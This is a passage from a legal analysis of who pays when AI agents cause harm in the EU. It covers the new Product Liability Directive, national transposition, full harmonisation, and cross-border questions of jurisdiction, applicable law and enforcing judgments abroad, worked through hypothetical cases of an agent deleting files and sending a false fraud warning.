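The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended considering compulsory insurance where harm could be frequent or severe and the operator is unlikely to be able to pay. It also suggested compensation funds for victims who have a valid claim that nobody can satisfy. Judges cannot create either scheme. A court can find that a careful company would have bought insurance, but only after the loss, when there is no policy to pay out. For motor vehicles, EU law requires both insurance and a body in each member state that compensates the victims of uninsured drivers. Companies that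 release AI agents have no general duty to insure them, and no equivalent body compensates the people those agents harm.

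## How EU law and national borders limit the courts

A judge who wants to use a general clause in a victim's favour may find that EU legislation already covers the issue. The EU has rules on defective products, and within their scope a national court must give victims exactly the protection those rules provide. National borders are a separate obstacle, because if D is in California or Hangzhou, S has to find a court that can hear its claim and then collect money from a company whose assets are mostly abroad.

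### A private user's claim under the new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 Product Liability Directive and extends its no-fault liability to software. The preamble, reproduced in full in *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), mentions AI systems by name and treats their providers as manufacturers, whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product outside the manufacturer's control and then markets it also counts as a manufacturer, which could include a company that fine-tunes D's model. Open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it commercially.

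Only natural persons can claim under the directive. Suppose D also sells its agent to private users, and the agent deletes the family photos of one of them, C, who pays €800 to recover them. The directive covers this cost because C does not use the photos for work. It also covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property, except the defective product itself and things that serve only professional purposes. *The new Product Liability Directive* (2026), a summary by the Belgian law firm Altius, notes that the old €500 minimum for property damage has gone. If C could restore the photos from a backup for free, C would have no financial loss to compensate.

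C has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. D can't avoid liability by warning users that the agent sometimes deletes things, because under the preamble a list of every conceivable side effect does not make a defective product safe. The court in Hangzhou, by contrast, counted a chatbot provider's notices in its favour. D also can't rely on a liability cap in its terms of sale.

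Judges must also consider how a product's ability to learn after release affects its safety. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm this causes. This is almost the opposite of the argument that developers are not at fault for what they could not predict. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, within their control, and they keep control for as long as they can send updates.

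Several rules make proof easier. If C's claim is plausible, a court can order D to disclose evidence, and may require it to compile new documents that a layperson can follow. The court presumes a defect if D doesn't comply, if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage C suffered, or if there was an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use. The preamble's example of a malfunction is an exploding glass bottle, and an assistant that deletes family photos without being asked is arguably another. Once a defect is established, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect.

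A further presumption applies when proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure. C then needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works, or even how its workings make the case hard to prove. D may rebut any of these presumptions.

D also has a defence if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, even if D's own engineers lacked it. The relevant time includes the whole period in which D controls the product. D has no such defence for the deletions, since it had seen three. Its position is better for novel behaviour, but even rare behaviour may be discoverable. If 300,000 test runs would have revealed it, a court could find that D had the necessary knowledge and merely did not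 pay for the tests. Bertolini objects that this defence brings fault back into a rule that is supposed to be strict.

Member states may drop the defence under certain conditions. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a law-firm survey updated in August 2026, reports that Finland's draft omits the defence and that nine other countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, chose to keep it.

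C is much worse off if the agent sends C's bank a false fraud warning. The directive does not impose liability for reputational harm or pure financial loss alone. D might also argue that the warning was information, which the preamble excludes from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice decided a case about incorrect information under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader injured her foot. The court held that the incorrect advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

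A developer whose chatbot gives dangerous medical advice will cite that ruling. The patient can answer that the chatbot is software, and that the directive's preamble covers damage that software causes when it runs. The directive does not settle the question, but the patient's reading seems better if the chatbot composed the advice itself, because the newspaper in the earlier case only printed a columnist's text.

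### Which countries are ready

The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. (The date was 9 December until a correction in May 2026.) Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantially changed product counts as newly placed on the market, whether the change comes from an update or from an AI system's continuous learning. An agent that D released in the summer of 2026 could therefore come under the new rules later.

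Each member state must pass its own law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, gives this picture:

| Progress in late summer 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
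| First steps only | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

The German parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). An Austrian ministry published a draft that month, but the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to an Austrian blog post (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The late countries will probably copy most of the directive's text, according to the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026).

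If C lives in a country that has missed the deadline for implementing the directive, C cannot sue D under the directive itself, because directives bind states and not private companies. But judges must interpret existing national law in line with a directive as far as its wording allows, and a general clause gives them a lot of room to do so. France was about ten years late in implementing the 1985 directive. In April 1998, three weeks before the French statute, the Cour de cassation decided a case about contaminated blood. It interpreted the old articles of the civil code in light of the directive and held that producers are liable for defects in their products, whether or not the victim had a contract with them. French judges could do something similar for software in 2027. It would be harder in Belgium, where the code's provision on things covers only tangible things.

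### What full harmonisation displaces

Under article 3 of the directive, member states may not keep or introduce stricter or more lenient rules than the directive's own. Lawyers call this full harmonisation. The 1985 directive had no such article, but the Court of Justice reached the same result in two judgments of 25 April 2002.

In *Commission v France*, the court objected to three features of the French statute. The statute allowed claims for property damage below €500, made suppliers liable on the same terms as manufacturers, and let manufacturers use certain defences only if they had taken steps to avert the harm. France had to remove all three features even though they favoured victims.

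*González Sánchez* concerned a Spanish patient who said she had caught hepatitis C from a blood transfusion. She relied on a 1984 consumer statute that was more generous than Spain's later law on defective products. The court held that consumers could lose such older rights when a country implemented the directive, but that the directive did not affect liability "based on other grounds", such as fault or a warranty against hidden defects. The new directive preserves claims on grounds "other than the defectiveness of a product".

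Whether the directive bars a claim therefore depends on why the defendant is liable, not on which article of the code the victim cites. C can't get around the directive by suing D as custodian of the agent's structure, because that claim also depends on an internal flaw in the product, as the Cour de cassation has accepted. C can still sue for fault under article 1240 of the French code or § 823 of the German one. Austria, too, applies general tort law, contract law and contracts with protective effect for third parties alongside its product liability statute, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026).

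Rules that presume fault are harder to classify. If the defendant can hardly ever rebut the presumption, the result is close to strict liability. Denmark wants to keep a rule requiring a distributor to show that neither it nor anyone earlier in the supply chain was careless. Reed Smith considers it uncertain whether this rule falls entirely outside the directive. D could raise similar doubts about Italy's article on dangerous activities, and perhaps about the German reversal of the burden of proof, although a manufacturer that took care can at least try to prove it.

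French courts had a related difficulty with claims based on ordinary fault. They required the victim to prove a fault distinct from the defect, which seemed to allow few claims, since a manufacturer's fault usually consists of selling something defective. This became important for patients who had taken Mediator, a diabetes drug that many doctors prescribed for weight loss and that damaged heart valves, because the two kinds of claim have different time limits. Claims under the product rules expire three years after the victim learns of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity, while victims of bodily injury have longer under the general law. The appeal court in Versailles rejected claims based on fault because it thought the patients were only restating their complaint about the defect.

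On 15 November 2023, the Cour de cassation disagreed. It held that a victim may sue under the general tort clause if the damage results from the producer's fault. The court's examples of such fault were keeping a product on the market while knowing of its defect and failing to watch for the risks it presents.

The Court of Justice named fault as a separate ground in 2002, and a victim who relies on it has to prove what the producer knew or should have looked for, which the directive does not require. Both points weigh against the objections that "distinct" now means little and that victims can use fault to escape the directive's time limits. The rulings fit D's deletions well, but not the first false fraud warning.

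Full harmonisation restricts S's claim less than C's. In 2009, in a case about a generator that caught fire in a Lyon hospital, the Court of Justice allowed France to compensate damage to professional property without requiring fault, because the 1985 directive covered only property for private use. Similarly, the new directive's ban on divergent rules concerns the protection of natural persons, and the directive leaves national law free to compensate other kinds of damage. It excludes professional data, so S has no claim under it, but this does not prohibit a national claim, even if the EU's aim was, as D may argue, to avoid excessive litigation. A French judge may therefore be freer to hold D strictly liable to S, a company, than to C, a consumer.

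### What remains for the general clauses

A victim still needs the general clauses, or some special statute, in these situations:

- *Business victims.* Companies cannot claim under the directive at all. A self-employed designer can claim for an injury, but not for lost work files, even if she also used them privately.
- *Reputation, privacy and discrimination.* None of these triggers liability under the directive.
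- *Pure financial loss.* The directive covers lost income only if it follows from an injury or from damage to protected property or data.
- *Ordinary distress.* Psychological harm has to be medically recognised, unless the distress results from other damage that the directive covers and national law compensates it.
- *Damage to the product itself.* If an agent corrupts its own software, the buyer has to rely on the contract.
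- *Deployers.* A company such as F, which merely uses the agent, is not a manufacturer.
- *Injunctions.* The directive provides only for compensation.
- *Expired claims.* The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

These gaps are large for software that mostly handles documents, messages and money, and S's whole claim falls within them. Bertolini regards the directive as a supplement of limited application and expects other tort rules to remain the main source of compensation.

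### Finding a court

Suppose S, F and the bank are all in Germany and D is an Irish company. The EU's Brussels I Regulation would let S sue either in Ireland, where D is based, or where the harmful event occurred. The Court of Justice interpreted the second option broadly in a 1976 case about a Dutch nursery whose plants were damaged by salt that a French mine had discharged into the Rhine. It held that the nursery could sue either where the mine had polluted the water or where the plants were damaged.

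This is harder to apply to a deleted file, because the damage might have occurred at S's offices or at a data centre in Finland. S cannot rely on the location of its bank account alone, because the Court of Justice has held that a purely financial loss there does not normally give the local courts jurisdiction. The false warning is easier to locate, since a German bank read it in Germany. In 2017 the court also allowed an Estonian company to sue at its centre of interests after a Swedish trade association blacklisted it online.

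For defendants outside the EU, each member state mostly applies its own jurisdiction rules, which often give its courts broad reach. German courts hear tort claims if either the conduct or the harm took place in their district, and a court in Hamburg issued its order against the American company xAI. Article 14 of the French Civil Code lets French citizens sue foreigners in France even if the dispute has no other link with the country, and EU law extends this right to anyone domiciled in France.

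If the manufacturer is outside the EU, a private user like C can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If C can't identify a responsible company within the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that differences between national laws may lead to forum shopping, where claimants choose the court whose law suits them best.

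### Choosing the law

A German court may have to apply another country's law. The EU's Rome II Regulation determines which law governs most claims outside contract, and this can be the law of any country, including the United States. As a general rule, the court applies the law of the country where the damage occurred, regardless of where the defendant acted or where indirect consequences followed. For the deleted files, D might again point to Finland as the place of damage.

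Rome II has a special rule for damage caused by products, which first looks to the law of the victim's home country, if the product was on sale there. D sold its agent to a German retailer, so German law would apply under this rule wherever the files were. But the regulation does not define "product", and it is not settled whether software counts as one.

The choice of law also decides who bears the burden of proof. If German law governs, its rule shifting the burden to manufacturers applies even in a foreign court. Powers to order disclosure, however, are procedural, so they depend on where S sues. The court can also take into account, as a matter of fact, the safety rules in force where D acted. D might use this to show that it complied with Californian standards, but Californian law would not be decisive.

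The false fraud warning may need a separate analysis, because Rome II excludes violations of privacy and personality rights, including defamation. Lawyers disagree about whether this exclusion covers a company's business reputation. The member states could not agree on a rule that satisfied both publishers and the people they write about, so each country uses its own. One judge could therefore have to apply two countries' laws to what the same agent did in one afternoon. In Germany, the law of the place where the defendant acted applies, unless the victim chooses early in the case the law of the place where the harm occurred. If S did not make that choice in time, a German judge might apply Californian law to a message that a German bank received. Dutch courts apply Rome II by analogy.

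### Collecting from a foreign developer

Other EU countries enforce German judgments without any special procedure. The United States has no treaty with Germany on recognising judgments, so state law determines whether an American court recognises a German one. The United States signed the Hague Judgments Convention in 2022 but is not bound by it because it has not ratified it, and the convention excludes defamation anyway.

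California, like most states, has adopted a uniform act under which its courts recognise final foreign judgments for money. The foreign court must have been impartial, given the defendant proper notice, and had jurisdiction by American standards. S could probably meet the last condition because D did business in Germany. A French judgment would probably fail that condition if the court's jurisdiction rested only on the claimant's nationality or domicile.

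The act does not cover injunctions or fines, which make up most of what claimants have won in the German cases on false AI statements. American courts can even block such orders. In 2017 a federal court in California barred enforcement in the United States of a Canadian order requiring Google to remove search results worldwide.

Damages for the fraud warning may also be hard to enforce in the United States. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, American courts may not enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as strongly as the US Constitution does, or the defendant would also have lost under American standards. On the second point, S could rely on a 1985 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld damages against a credit-reporting agency that had wrongly told five subscribers that a building company was bankrupt. The Court gave such reports less constitutional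 protection because they concerned a private matter. A false warning to one bank is similar, but S would still need a finding that D was at fault. American courts would be much more likely to refuse enforcement of an award that treated the output as D's own statement regardless of the care D had taken.

One advantage of suing an American company is that a federal statute lets people involved in foreign proceedings ask an American court for evidence from companies in its district. S could sue in Germany and ask a Californian court to order D to produce its test records, an order a German judge might not make. The American court may refuse or narrow the request, but this could be S's best chance of learning about the three deletions.

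Chinese courts enforce foreign judgments if there is a treaty or reciprocity. France, Italy and Spain have treaties with China, but Germany does not, so German judgments depend on reciprocity. A Berlin court recognised a Chinese judgment in 2006, and a Wuhan court recognised a German insolvency ruling in 2013. Since 2022 the Supreme People's Court has interpreted reciprocity more liberally, and it may now be enough that German law would allow recognition of a similar Chinese judgment. However, a Saarbrücken court refused to recognise a Chinese judgment in 2021 because it found no reciprocity, and a Chinese defendant would cite that refusal. S could instead sue in China, where the fault rule would apply to its claim if the court chose Chinese law.

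S may find it easiest to collect from the fees F pays D. If F pays monthly, S can ask a German court to redirect the payments to S until D has paid the judgment, without involving any court abroad. But large developers often bill European customers through a subsidiary, for instance in Ireland. The fees then belong to a separate company, and S can't take them for D's debt unless it can show that the subsidiary is liable too. D may still obey an injunction that no American court would enforce, because it wants to keep its other European customers.
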